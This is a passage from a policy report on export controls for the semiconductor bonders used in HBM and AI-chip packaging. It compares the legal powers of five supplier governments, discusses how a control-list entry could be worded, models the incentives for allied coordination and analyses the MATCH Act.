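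A Dutch list entry would not cover the finished bonders that Besi ships from Malaysia, but Dutch law covers brokering, which includes arranging a sale between two countries outside the EU. The brokering control could apply to Besi staff in Duiven who arrange such a sale. For goods outside Annex I, however, it applies only to those intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

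If the Dutch entry also covered bonder technology, Besi would need a licence to send new design data from the Netherlands to Malaysia, and officials could try to make approval depend on where the finished machines go. Officials could do little about drawings and software already in Malaysia. Besi could also send the data from its Austrian site unless Austria had a matching control.

### Germany

The German national control list, which the European Commission reproduces in full, contains no bonder. Its chipmaking entries cover certain dry etchers, scanning electron microscopes and equipment for testing wafers at very low temperatures. In July 2024, Germany added a group of items related to chipmaking by amending its Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance, without a Wassenaar decision. It could do the same for the bonders that SUSS and ASMPT AMICRA make. The available record does not show how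 long the 2024 amendment took to prepare.

Germany's export control law does not seem to prevent it from naming China in an entry for bonders, although Allen and Goldston report German officials as saying that a control aimed at particular countries has to go through sanctions. The German list requires licences for some heavy trailers only if they are going to one of a few named countries, including Pakistan, and for some helicopters going to countries that include Cuba. Neither Pakistan nor Cuba is under an EU arms embargo. Germany may still prefer not to name China.

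Germany can also restrict individual sales, even of machines that are not on a control list. Section 6 of its Foreign Trade and Payments Act allows officials to restrict a transaction or other action to avert a danger to interests such as essential security, foreign relations or public order. For example, officials could prohibit SUSS from delivering a hybrid bonder to a particular Chinese memory maker if they could show such a danger.

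Germany's Section 6 power is the closest equivalent to an end-user control among the three EU supplier countries, although Allen and Goldston record no German end-user controls. It is much narrower than the Entity List because officials have to know about each transaction and justify each order individually. Section 6 could also cover a repair contract or a spare-parts shipment, since it extends to "actions" as well as transactions.

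Germany's general end-use powers are those in the EU regulation, plus a national provision on unlisted goods for nuclear facilities in certain countries, which do not include China. Germany has not extended the EU powers to cases of mere suspicion or added wider controls on technical assistance.

### Austria

There is no public sign that Austria lists either EV Group's wafer bonders or the chip bonders that Besi designs there. The European Commission records Austria among the countries that have used Article 9 to control unlisted goods, but Austria did not contribute to the compilation of national lists that Lester described in July 2026. Its absence from the compilation is weak evidence that the bonders are unlisted, since Germany did not contribute either and has a long national list. EV Group's customers and competitors should ask the Austrian authorities before assuming that its bonders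 are free of national controls.

Austria, like the Netherlands, can add a bonder under Article 9. It has no existing control on chipmaking tools from which to estimate how long this would take. The Dutch examples suggest that it could take a few months once the government decides to act, though Austria might need longer to prepare its first such entry.

An Austrian exporter has a stricter duty than a Dutch or German one when the intended use is suspicious. Under Austria's First Foreign Trade Regulation, it needs a licence for an unlisted product if it has grounds for suspecting one of the uses in Article 4. If EV Group learned that a buyer of a temporary bonder had a contract to make electronics for a weapons programme, it might have to apply for a licence before the authorities contacted it. Suspicion that the buyer would make HBM for commercial processors would not trigger this duty.

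Austria has no general power to list civilian companies as prohibited buyers. It can require a broker to get authorisation once officials have told the broker about a covered use, and it can stop goods in transit for the same uses. The Commission's tables show no Austrian extension of the controls on technical assistance. Austria could still restrict support for EV Group's machines in China by adding the machines, their spare parts and their software to its control list.

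### Japan

Japan controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which covers goods in Article 48 and technology in Article 25. The government can also control goods that no international regime covers if it considers their export an obstacle to international peace and security.

Japan placed export controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023. CSIS says they include lithography, etching, deposition, heat treatment, cleaning and inspection tools, and does not mention bonders. Japan added scanning electron microscopes and certain transistor technology in September 2024 and proposed another 21 items in January 2025. There is no report that these changes included bonding equipment, but a seller of Japanese bonders would need to check the current list.

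The 2023 Japanese and Dutch controls took about four months from announcement to enforcement, and Chinese buyers used that time to stockpile equipment. Allen and Goldston cite a *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data, which found that imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

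Japan has an official end-user list, unlike the EU countries. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) added 42 entities to it in January 2025. The list covers organisations with possible links to weapons of mass destruction, and officials told CSIS that they planned another for military end users. METI could use these lists against a chipmaker with suspected weapons links, but not against one simply for making advanced memory.

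METI has since widened its end-use controls. According to the Japanese company TIMEWELL, rules that took effect on 9 October 2025 require more checks on the uses and users of machine tools, integrated circuits and drone parts. TIMEWELL's description does not mention bonders, and since Japan's end-use controls have traditionally concerned weapons, the new rules probably do not cover a bonder for a commercial HBM line. The change took six months from publication to enforcement, longer than the 2023 equipment controls took.

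Japan's power over services is similarly limited to those connected with weapons of mass destruction. For listed equipment, it can require licences for spare parts that are also listed and control technical data under Article 25. Like the Netherlands, it can consider the buyer and the use when deciding on a licence. Japanese officials did not plan to refuse most applications under the 2023 controls, so adding a bonder to the list would not necessarily stop sales to China.

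Companies have already avoided a Japanese export control by moving production abroad. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. This was legal because the control did not cover goods made outside Japan. Moving production of a complex bonder would be harder, but a company that already has a suitable foreign factory, such as Besi, could do it quickly.

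### South Korea

South Korea's export control list reflects those of Wassenaar and the other international regimes. As of March 2025, South Korea had not joined the Netherlands and Japan in controlling advanced chipmaking tools beyond those lists, and no later report shows that it has added any chip-bonding equipment.

South Korea has had the legal means to control items outside the international export control regimes only since August 2024. Article 19 of its Foreign Trade Act previously tied its control list to those regimes, so a Russian veto at Wassenaar could also keep an item off the Korean list. An amendment then added items covered by "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation". Allen and Goldston conclude that South Korea could now adopt controls that a smaller group of countries had agreed on.

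The amendment does not clearly allow South Korea to act alone. The other supplier governments do not appear to control TC bonders, so South Korea has no foreign control to match. An agreement with the Netherlands and Japan on a common description would be a much safer legal basis than a request from the United States, because "multilateral" normally means more than two countries. It is unclear how formal such an agreement would have to be, and no precedent shows how long South Korea would take to turn one into a binding list.

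South Korea's other export control powers would not easily make up for leaving TC bonders off its control list. Its list of prohibited buyers follows United Nations sanctions, which do not cover Chinese memory makers. Its controls on unlisted goods and on services apply to weapons of mass destruction. Officials therefore have no clear export control power to stop Hanmi from selling an unlisted TC bonder to a Chinese memory maker or repairing one there.

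A separate South Korean law to protect industrial technology requires companies to get government approval before exporting any of 76 listed "national core technologies". It also lets the government review foreign investment in companies that hold them. According to a U.S. industry report that Allen and Goldston quote, South Korea has often used this law to stop technology transfers to China, even those with no direct link to weapons. If the list covered bonder designs, the government could stop a Korean maker from sharing them with a Chinese partner. But the law concerns technology, so it probably would not prevent the sale of a finished machine.

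### Missing powers and unused ones

The table shows what each government could do about a bonder exported from its territory. "Article 4 uses" means use in weapons of mass destruction and the military uses that the EU regulation covers.

| Government | Bonder on its list? | Can it add one without Wassenaar? | Time from announcement | Control by buyer | Control by use, if unlisted | Servicing and spare parts |
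|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | none reported | yes | one day to six months | through licences for listed goods | Article 4 uses | parts, software and data if listed |
| Germany | no | yes | unclear | through licences, or by order against a single sale | Article 4 uses, or by order against a single sale | as for the Netherlands, or by order in a single case |
| Austria | none reported | yes | untested for chip tools | through licences for listed goods | Article 4 uses, including suspected ones | parts, software and data if listed |
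| Japan | none reported | yes | about four months in 2023 | through licences; separate list for weapons concerns | mainly weapons | parts and data if listed |
| South Korea | none reported | probably only with other countries | untested | through licences; separate list based on UN sanctions | weapons of mass destruction | parts and data if listed |

Some of these limits are legal. None of the five governments has a general power to name a civilian memory maker and require a licence for every bonder it buys, or a standing rule that covers an unlisted bonder because the buyer will use it to stack HBM. They would probably need new legislation for either, and the three EU countries might need a change to the dual-use regulation.

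A list entry would make most of these limits less important because officials could consider the buyer and the use in each licence decision. If the entry also covered parts, software and technical data, officials would have considerable influence over servicing. The entry would not cover a repair that needed none of these, or a bonder from a foreign factory that no longer depended on supplies from the home country.

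The Netherlands, Germany and Japan have all used their national powers to control other chipmaking tools, so their lack of a bonder entry is a matter of policy rather than legal power. It does not prove that they are unwilling to add one, since they may have rejected a control or may never have received a detailed proposal. A government using Article 9 also has to explain why bonders affect public security, which is harder for a machine that assembles many ordinary products.

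Germany's response to a U.S. request in March 2024 is clearer evidence of unwillingness. The United States asked it to stop Carl Zeiss from shipping optical components used in advanced chipmaking to China, and Bloomberg reported that Germany was reluctant. Germany could already restrict individual transactions, so a lack of legal authority does not fully explain its reluctance.

South Korea's ability to control exports depends on both its law and its politics. Before August 2024, its law was a serious obstacle to controls outside the international regimes. It can now join other governments in such controls but had not done so by March 2025. Its law might still not allow a plan in which South Korea restricts TC bonders first and other suppliers follow later.

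## Drafting a control that catches AI packaging and spares ordinary packaging

A list entry would give the supplier governments most of the power over bonders that they now lack, so its wording matters a great deal. The drafters would want to cover the machines that build HBM and AI processors and leave out those that package phone chips and camera sensors. They can do this by describing the machine, naming the buyers, specifying a use, or combining these.

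### Machines, buyers or uses

In the congressional testimony *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025), a former White House and State Department official, argues that country-wide controls are fairly easy to apply and leave fewer openings for diversion inside China. But because these controls describe the product and not the buyer, they apply equally to an HBM plant and a laptop-processor plant that uses the same machine. Makers can also design a product to fall just outside the description.

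A list of buyers can fall behind as new companies appear. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025) found that the American toolmaker Lam Research may have moved some sales in 2023 and 2024 from restricted Chinese companies to newer substitutes that the United States restricted only later. The committee did not allege that any toolmaker broke the law, so a buyer list can fail even when exporters obey it. Listed companies can also face lenient rules, and McGuire names XMC, a subsidiary of the flash-memory maker YMTC, among those that can get licences more easily than their parents.

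An end-use control relies on what the buyer discloses. In Schneider's *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, a discussion recorded the day the December 2024 rule came out, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that CXMT had relabelled a 17-nanometre memory process as 18.5 nanometres to escape an 18-nanometre limit. Gregory Allen of CSIS took it as a sign that end-use controls had not stopped enough sales when so many chip plants were added to the Entity List. He added that a listing helps licensing officers when a buyer's lawyers swear that their client makes no advanced chips.

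"AI packaging" would be hard to define as a use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) dropped the "front-end" limit from its control on supplies to Chinese equipment makers, partly to end questions about which tools the control covered and partly because goods supposedly meant for packaging tools could go into chip-fabrication tools instead.

Governments can also write a broad entry and then grant licences selectively, as the bureau did for HBM. Shipments to China need a licence, but officials presume approval if neither the recipient nor its parent company is headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Otherwise they presume denial. A similar policy for bonders would let foreign-owned packaging plants in China keep buying them. Chinese makers of camera sensors would need a further exception, and exporters would have to apply for licences even for sales that nobody objects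 to.

### What an accuracy limit would catch

The table compares the published accuracy of five Besi machines with four illustrative limits. For this comparison, a control covers any bonder that places chips to within the stated distance.

| Machine | Published accuracy | 10 µm | 3 µm | 1 µm | 0.2 µm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8800 FC QUANTUM hS (flip-chip) | 4 µm | caught | no | no | no |
| 8800 FC QUANTUM advX (flip-chip) | 4 µm, or 3 µm as an option | caught | only with the option | no | no |
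| 8800 TC advanced | 2 µm | caught | caught | no | no |
| 9800 TC next | 0.5–0.8 µm | caught | caught | caught | no |
| 8800 CHAMEO ultra plus AC (hybrid) | 0.1 µm | caught | caught | caught | caught |

The existing U.S. paragraph on hybrid circuits sets a 10-micrometre limit, which does not separate these machines. A 0.2-micrometre limit would catch only the hybrid bonder and miss the machines that stack today's HBM.

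The 1-micrometre limit would do little to hinder HBM production. According to Kulicke & Soffa, contacts 35 micrometres apart require a bonder accurate to 2 micrometres, and contacts 10 micrometres apart require one accurate to 0.8. By linear interpolation, a bonder accurate to 1 micrometre can handle contacts about 14 micrometres apart. Saroha puts the usual spacing for TC bonding of HBM and processors at 20 to 80 micrometres. An equipment maker could therefore stay just outside the limit and still sell a machine precise enough for current HBM.

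Three micrometres works best of the four. It catches both TC bonders and only one flip-chip machine, the advX with its high-accuracy option. Changing the entry from "3 micrometres or better" to "finer than 3 micrometres" would exclude that machine too, without changing any other result. Some HBM could still escape the control, because extending the same line suggests that a 3-micrometre machine can handle contacts roughly 56 micrometres apart.

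Because the categories are so close, drafters would have to specify how to measure accuracy. Placement errors vary from chip to chip, and a maker can quote them at one standard deviation or at three. If a bonder's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 micrometres, its accuracy is 0.7 micrometres by the first convention and 2.1 by the second, so a 1-micrometre limit would catch it only under the first. Speed matters too, since a machine may place chips more accurately when it runs slowly. Drafters would also need to test any limit against machines from Hanmi and SEMES, which dominate the HBM market, because five products from one maker are a small sample.

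### Contact spacing, force and thin chips

Contact spacing is a property of the buyer's chip, so an exporter may not learn it from the order. It is also a poor guide to strategic importance. Raaijmakers (2023), in *Besi holds the best cards in advanced packaging*, gives a spacing of 0.8 micrometres for YMTC's flash memory, just under 10 for the extra memory on some AMD processors, and 36 for Intel's Meteor Lake, a laptop processor. A limit of 10 micrometres would miss today's HBM but catch the flash memory and the AMD parts, some of which go into desktop computers. A limit of 40 would catch at least some HBM, but also the laptop processor.

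Bonding force separates TC from flip-chip machines more clearly than accuracy does. The advX presses with at most 50 newtons, the 8800 TC advanced with up to 250 and the 9800 TC next with at least 500, so an illustrative floor of 100 newtons falls in a wide gap. The 8800 TC advanced and an upgraded advX differ in accuracy by only 1 micrometre. A force floor would miss hybrid bonders, which press very lightly. Makers could also stay below it by selling a 90-newton TC bonder, since a small memory chip may not need the full force of a machine built for large processors.

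A condition that the tool itself heats the chip would be harder to design around, because a TC bonder cannot melt the solder without that heat. Memory makers might get around the condition by using mass reflow with a good flip-chip machine, and the control would give them a reason to try.

The ability to stack thinned chips comes closest to describing HBM production. Ordinary flash-memory packages also contain stacks of thinned chips, but wires connect them, so an entry would have to specify chips with TSVs. The main difficulty is that a machine's ability to handle a chip 50 micrometres thick depends partly on its pick-up tools, which a plant can change after delivery. Stacking ability would therefore work better as a question for licensing officers to ask than as the only test in an entry.

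An entry might combine these features in two paragraphs. This is an illustration, not a tested draft:

- chip bonders that heat the chip through the bonding tool, can press with more than 100 newtons, and place chips to within 3 micrometres at three standard deviations;
- chip-to-wafer bonders designed to join copper contacts without solder, whatever their accuracy.

The first paragraph would catch both TC bonders in the table, provided Besi quotes accuracy in the same way. The second would catch the hybrid bonder. Neither would cover the flip-chip machines or any wafer-to-wafer bonder. A TC bonder for laptop processors would still need a licence, and officials would have to decide whether to grant it based on the buyer and the product.

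### What a broad control would cost

Saroha values advanced packaging at about $54 billion in 2025. High-end packaging, which includes interposers and HBM, accounted for about $12 billion of that. Much of the remaining $42 billion comes from flip-chip and similar packages for phones, computers and other ordinary products. A 10-micrometre limit would require licences for many of the machines that make these packages.

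A control on flip-chip bonders would hurt phone-processor production much more than one on hybrid bonders. At a 2023 industry forum that Raaijmakers describes, a Qualcomm representative said the company had no hybrid-bonded product on its roadmap because the method cost too much. Phone processors sell for tens of dollars, while buyers of data-centre processors can pay hundreds or thousands.

Wafer-to-wafer bonders have the largest ordinary market among hybrid bonders. Almost every mobile phone contains an image sensor made with them, and EV Group had hundreds of such machines in use by 2023. They also need very fine alignment, as YMTC's 0.8-micrometre spacing shows. A strict accuracy limit that treated both kinds of hybrid bonder alike could therefore catch camera-sensor equipment while missing the TC bonders that stack HBM.

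Leaving wafer-to-wafer machines out of the entry avoids that result but could keep them available to a group trying to make HBM. YMTC uses EV Group's equipment for flash memory, and Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* noted reports in December 2024 that YMTC's subsidiary XMC was increasing its efforts to produce HBM. A government worried about that group could restrict it by name where its law allows, without requiring licences for every camera-sensor plant. If wafer-to-wafer bonding later becomes the standard way to build three-dimensional DRAM, the drafters would have to reconsider the exclusion.

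### Upgrades and alternative methods

If a buyer could add the advX's high-accuracy option after delivery, a 3-micrometre control would do little unless it also covered the upgrade. The entry could apply to any bonder that can reach that accuracy while keeping its main hardware, and separately to the parts and software that upgrade a machine to that level. Exporters would then have to assess the accuracy their machines could reach after an upgrade as well as their accuracy at delivery.

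Another solution is to drop performance thresholds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), a bill usually called the MATCH Act, would cover all TSV etching and deposition tools regardless of performance, although it does not name bonders. Makers could not avoid such a control by weakening a machine, but old and low-performance machines would need licences too.

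Definitions based on a bonding method can become outdated. Kulicke & Soffa has been developing a TC process that cleans copper contacts with formic acid and joins them directly, without solder. An entry that defined hybrid bonding by its insulator bond would not cover a machine that uses this process, but the heat-and-force paragraph above should cover it.

Experts disagree about how fine a spacing TC bonding can reach. Paul Lindner, EV Group's technology director, told Raaijmakers that it might reach 7 micrometres, and perhaps 5 or 3. Stefan Chitoraga, an analyst at Yole, called that extremely aggressive and doubted that high-volume production below 5 micrometres would be possible within ten years. Lindner's view carries some weight because EV Group sells equipment for hybrid bonding, the rival method. Saroha reports that TC bonding without flux has already gone below 10 micrometres in demonstrations,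 but these are still far from volume production. If governments controlled only hybrid bonders, Chinese plants would have a stronger reason to invest in these finer forms of TC bonding.

### Parts, software and servicing

A control on finished bonders would not stop a Chinese toolmaker from buying foreign parts and building its own. Patel made this point about chipmaking tools in general, saying that the December 2024 rule did not seem to cover subsystems unless the buyer was on the Entity List. Section 744.23 already requires a licence for listed U.S. parts that will go into Chinese chipmaking equipment, so the gap is smaller than Patel's point suggests. The gap is wider for other countries' parts, because U.S. allies had not restricted exports to Chinese toolmakers, apart from components specially designed for the tools they control country-wide, as McGuire reported in November 2025. Japan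 and the United States are the largest sources of subsystems, and if only one of them imposed a control, toolmakers could often switch to suppliers in the other.

Parts are also harder than bonders to control without affecting ordinary industry, because many kinds of factory machine contain cameras, motors and precision stages. An entry limited to parts "specially designed" for a listed bonder, such as its heated bonding tool, would avoid most of that harm but leave the general-purpose parts available. The House Select Committee on the CCP recommended regularly asking the industry which components are critical. The answers would help drafters keep such a list short and current.

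Controls on technology do not affect what a company has already received. Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* describes a packaging licence that the processor designer AMD granted in 2016, with backing from a Chinese state fund. The licence covers plants in China and Malaysia and never expires. A control-list entry on bonder technology would mainly affect later designs, software and process recipes.

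Controls on servicing are attractive because a government can still use them after a machine has been delivered. The MATCH Act defines servicing to include repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and process adjustments. For HBM, help with process adjustments could be worth more than repairs, because even a small rise in the success rate per bond saves many tall stacks.

Analysts disagree about how much a servicing ban would achieve. McGuire expects one to gradually degrade China's advanced chip production. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026) is more sceptical, because foreign toolmakers mostly employ local engineers in China, who could go on repairing the same machines for a new employer. Replacement parts would be a bigger problem, but Chinese makers and unauthorised suppliers could provide some of them. Both sources discuss lithography, etching and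 deposition tools. Bonders are simpler than lithography machines, so local engineers could probably keep them running more easily, and a servicing ban would hurt most when a plant was introducing a taller stack or a new bonding method.

### The other machines on a hybrid bonding line

Hybrid bonding also needs machines that polish, cut, clean and activate the surfaces. In 2023, Raaijmakers put the price of a line that cleans, activates and bonds at €5 million to €6 million, split about evenly between Applied Materials and Besi. Controlling the preparation equipment could therefore back up a control on the bonder, and the United States already has jurisdiction over Applied Materials' American-made tools. But EV Group sells preparation equipment from Austria, so a U.S. control would need Austrian support.

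These tools differ in how much ordinary production depends on them. Chip plants use polishing and cleaning equipment throughout fabrication, so a broad control on either would affect much more than packaging. Plasma dicing, which cuts chips apart by etching, is a better candidate. Saroha rates it a strong fit for HBM and other stacked memory and for hybrid bonding, a medium fit for image sensors, and a weak fit for ordinary power and analogue chips. A control would still affect some sensor makers. A plant that lost access to plasma dicing could also fall back on laser cutting, which the survey rates as a medium fit for both HBM and hybrid bonding.

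The overlap can also help drafters. Wang points out that many etching and lithography tools are used for HBM, processors and advanced packaging, so a restriction aimed at one tends to slow the others. For the same reason, existing controls on chip fabrication may already hold back Chinese HBM, so a bonder control should be judged only on the further delay it causes.

### Published proposals and the objections to them

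The proposal closest to a bonder control comes from AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). It argues that future generations of HBM will probably depend on hybrid bonding, so the United States should consider restricting hybrid bonding systems, plasma dicing and overlay metrology, which measures how well layers line up.

Timing is the main weakness of this proposal. The article describes CXMT as making second-generation HBM and developing the third, and TC bonders can stack both, so a hybrid-only control would not affect CXMT's current production. There is still a good argument for acting early, because Chinese memory makers have had little reason to stockpile hybrid bonders. It may be too late to restrict current HBM production, since AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT probably has enough chipmaking equipment for its HBM production through 2026 or 2027, though that estimate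 covers equipment in general and may not hold for TC bonders.

The article also calls for tighter control of HBM itself. The HBM entry in the U.S. rule does not cover memory once it is packaged with a processor. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited this in late 2024 and early 2025 by loosely attaching Samsung memory to very simple processors, so that buyers in China could remove it. AI Frontiers proposes that BIS warn packaging companies to watch for such orders. SemiAnalysis judged that this trade had since stopped, but the episode shows how a rule based on a package's form can encourage companies to change that form.

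McGuire and the House Select Committee on the CCP both propose a much broader limit. They would control all chipmaking equipment that can process 300-millimetre wafers, because advanced chip production uses only that size. Neither proposal singles out bonders, but the wording seems to cover any that work on these wafers, including many flip-chip machines and the wafer-to-wafer bonders that make camera sensors. McGuire accepts that breadth and wants to slow China's production of older chips as well. A government that wants to spare ordinary packaging would need a narrower test than wafer size.

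*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, 2024) argues that controls push Chinese companies to replace U.S. technology or invent ways around it, and uses advanced packaging as a leading example. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, which sell chipmaking equipment and would lose sales under wider controls, funded the report. But CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* says packaging can combine less capable chips into a system that performs like a leading-edge one. If so, leaving packaging equipment uncontrolled weakens the existing controls on chips.

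TSV etching is an early test of the objection. In June 2025, six months after the United States imposed its strict control on TSV etchers, TrendForce reported that the Chinese toolmaker AMEC had told investors its deep TSV etcher could support mass production. AMEC must have begun developing such a complex machine well before the control, so the restriction did not start the project, although it may have brought AMEC more customers. Drafters of a bonder entry should expect Chinese makers to gain customers in the same way, and should review the limits as those makers improve.

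## Getting supplier governments to act together

Even a well-drafted control-list entry for bonders will achieve little if only one supplier government adopts it. That country's bonder makers lose sales at once, but the security benefit depends on whether other supplier governments impose the same restrictions.

### Two suppliers, one restrained and one free

Suppose countries A and B each sell 10 TC bonders a year to Chinese memory makers, at $2 million apiece. If A stops selling and B does not, B can backfill, or take the sales A has given up. Assume B replaces eight of A's 10 machines. The table shows each country's yearly sales to China and how many machines China receives.

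| | B keeps selling | B imposes a control |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps selling** | A $20m, B $20m; China gets 20 | A $36m, B $0; China gets 18 |
| **A imposes a control** | A $0, B $36m; China gets 18 | A $0, B $0; China gets none |

If A acts alone, it gives up $20 million to keep two machines out of China, or $10 million per machine, and B gains $16 million. If both act, they give up a total of $40 million to keep out 20 machines, or $2 million per machine.

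Whether they can agree depends on how much each government values keeping one machine out of China, whichever country would have supplied it:

- **Below $1 million:** neither government wants a control, even a joint one.
- **Between $1 million and $2 million:** both prefer a joint control to none, but each would do better still by dropping out and taking the other's sales.
- **Between $2 million and $10 million:** each will act if it is confident that the other will.
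- **Above $10 million:** each will act alone.

If governments value the control at $1.5 million, an agreement needs a penalty for dropping out or a payment for staying in. If they value it at $5 million, reassurance is enough, such as a shared start date and regular exchanges of licensing decisions. Governments that disagree about the danger of Chinese HBM may therefore need different inducements to join the same control.

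Lost sales overstate the cost of a control because a maker may sell the same machine to someone else. If makers could recover three-quarters of the money that way, all the thresholds above would fall by three-quarters. Hanmi expects demand for HBM bonders to exceed supply from 2027. If it is right, a control would cost less then, and a supplier not bound by the control would have fewer spare machines to replace the blocked sales.

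More suppliers make agreement harder. Suppose five countries each sell China four machines a year. If four of them impose a control and the fifth replaces 80% of the missing machines, the fifth sells about 17, more than four times its usual number, and China loses only about three. In practice, a maker can rarely expand that fast. If the fifth country could only double its sales to eight, the control would still keep 12 machines out of China. A joint control can therefore work for a while without a small supplier, but not without one that has a lot of spare capacity.

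### The 2023 arrangement

The closest precedent is the arrangement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands on chip-fabrication tools. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of these tools to advanced Chinese chip plants without waiting for its allies. This left Japanese and Dutch toolmakers free to take some of their American competitors' sales.

Officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Both allies announced their controls in March. Japan's took effect on 23 July and the Dutch ones on 1 September, so American companies faced restrictions for more than nine months before either ally's controls began.

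The allies matched much of the U.S. list of tools, including advanced lithography and deposition equipment. The arrangement did not cover bonders. The allies did not match the U.S. limits on what citizens may do for Chinese plants, or the U.S. control on unlisted goods for advanced chip production. Each government made its own licensing decisions, and neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as the target.

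The United States later used its own jurisdiction to control some equipment that the allies had left out. In October 2023 it extended its licence requirements to some older ASML lithography machines bound for advanced Chinese plants. In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring licences for those machines itself, which returned the licensing decisions to Dutch officials. US pressure evidently helped to widen the Dutch controls.

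An agreement on bonders would be harder to reach than the 2023 agreement with the Netherlands and Japan. In 2023 the United States had already restricted its own large toolmakers and could ask its allies to share the burden. It has no bonder maker of similar size, so it would be asking other countries to bear nearly all the cost. More governments would also have to take part, because the Netherlands and Japan cannot stop sales from South Korea or Singapore. Agreement would be easier in one respect, because much less money is at stake with bonders than with lithography machines.

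### Exemptions, payments and pressure

One way to win agreement is to write a U.S. rule that covers foreign-made goods but exempts countries that impose their own controls. The December 2024 rule exempts countries partly because they have the authority to control key equipment, whether or not they have used it on bonders. An exempt government therefore has little reason to control bonders. BIS could instead exempt a country's bonders only if that country imposes a matching control. It could also offer South Korea a place in Supplement 4 if the country agrees to restrict the most capable machines itself. Korean makers could then sell bonders from stock in China without a U.S. licence.

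Governments could also compensate the makers or help them sell elsewhere. TechInsights' figures imply that the market for HBM bonders is about $460 million a year. If China bought 10% of that, a control would cost the makers about $46 million in annual sales. By contrast, a U.S. bill to restrict sales of older lithography machines could threaten €5–7 billion ($5.4–7.6 billion) of ASML's sales in China, according to an estimate by the research firm Morningstar reported in ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026).

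Compensating the makers of HBM bonders is therefore affordable. The compensation could come as orders from new packaging plants in the United States or allied countries instead of cash. Making up for lost growth is harder, because a maker that leaves China also gives up future orders there.

The third method is pressure through U.S. jurisdiction. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, argues that American and allied servicing is speeding up China's work on its own lithography tools, and that existing U.S. rules offer a response. One is General Prohibition 10, which bars people from servicing or otherwise dealing with an item subject to the EAR if they know of a violation involving it. The rule could stop an allied engineer from repairing an illegally diverted bonder but not one the buyer obtained lawfully.

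U.S. pressure can work quickly because almost every bonder contains chips that BIS presumes were made with U.S. tools. But it also gives allied governments a reason to resist, even when they share the American concern about China. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States must rally its partners to keep critical chipmaking equipment from China.

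### What the MATCH Act would require

The MATCH Act, as introduced in the House by Representative Michael Baumgartner on 2 April 2026, would allow 150 days for negotiations to get allies to match U.S. controls. If they had not done so by then, the United States would extend its own controls to their exports.

Baumgartner has since softened the bill, and in June he offered the new version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The table compares this version with the original House text.

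| | Original bill | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Equipment covered from the start | immersion lithography, TSV etching and deposition, cryogenic etching and cobalt deposition tools; tools that already need a licence for a listed adversary; presumptively, all of 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 | all of 3B001 and 3B002, and a widened version of one lithography paragraph in 3B993 |
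| Chinese plants covered | makers of advanced chips; SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and toolmakers, with their affiliates and many partners | makers of advanced chips; SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if U.S. end-user or end-use controls already restrict them; toolmakers |
| Policy on licence applications | denial | presumption of denial |

Both versions exempt existing plants in China that foreign companies own and operate, unless another part of the definition covers them. The original also named 15 Chinese companies, 10 of them toolmakers, that it described as working to produce advanced chips.

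Under the June amendment, U.S. agencies would start negotiating with allies on the day the act became law. Within 90 days they would identify the key equipment and plants, in consultation with allies. Within 120 days they would report to Congress on the talks and any further incentives allies might need. Within 240 days they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted equivalent controls, or send Congress a list of those that had not.

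The fallback would then apply to the countries on that list. The Commerce Department would have to do three things:

- restrict their exports of key equipment to all of China, apart from the exempt foreign-owned plants;
- require a licence for servicing in the key plants;
- prohibit exports from those countries to the key plants of any item that the United States can bring under its jurisdiction.

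An ally could get these controls lifted by adopting its own. If the agencies later found that the ally had weakened its controls, even just by approving licences too freely, they would have to reimpose the U.S. controls within 60 days. The whole arrangement would expire after five years.

In the two-supplier example, the fallback would remove the $16 million that B gains from A's restraint. It would help most where governments value a joint control but are tempted to drop out of it, and less where they sincerely disagree about whether the control is worthwhile.

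The deadline gives a reluctant government little time to act, but it is long enough for Chinese buyers to stockpile. If the June terms became law on 20 December 2026, allies would have until 17 August 2027, or 16 October with the extension. The first Dutch controls took almost six months from announcement to enforcement. At that pace, the Netherlands would have to decide within about two months of enactment to meet the August deadline. Besi needs six to nine months to deliver a hybrid bonder, so a Chinese buyer that ordered on the day of enactment might receive the machine in time. The agencies would have to report steps against stockpiling only if they sought the extension.

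### Whether the act reaches bonders

The June amendment does not name bonders or cover them automatically. It automatically covers only 3B001, 3B002 and part of 3B993, and the control list either places bonders in 3B991 or does not list them. The amendment also drops the original bill's specific mention of through-silicon via (TSV) tools, although etchers that meet the 3B001 thresholds remain covered.

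The agencies could add a bonder to the key equipment if China and the other listed adversaries do not make it in high volume with capabilities comparable to American and allied machines. A hybrid bonder is the most likely candidate, and an ordinary flip-chip bonder is the least likely because its technology is older and easier to copy. The examples of parts that the agencies would have to review include lasers, optics and electrostatic chucks, but no bonder components.

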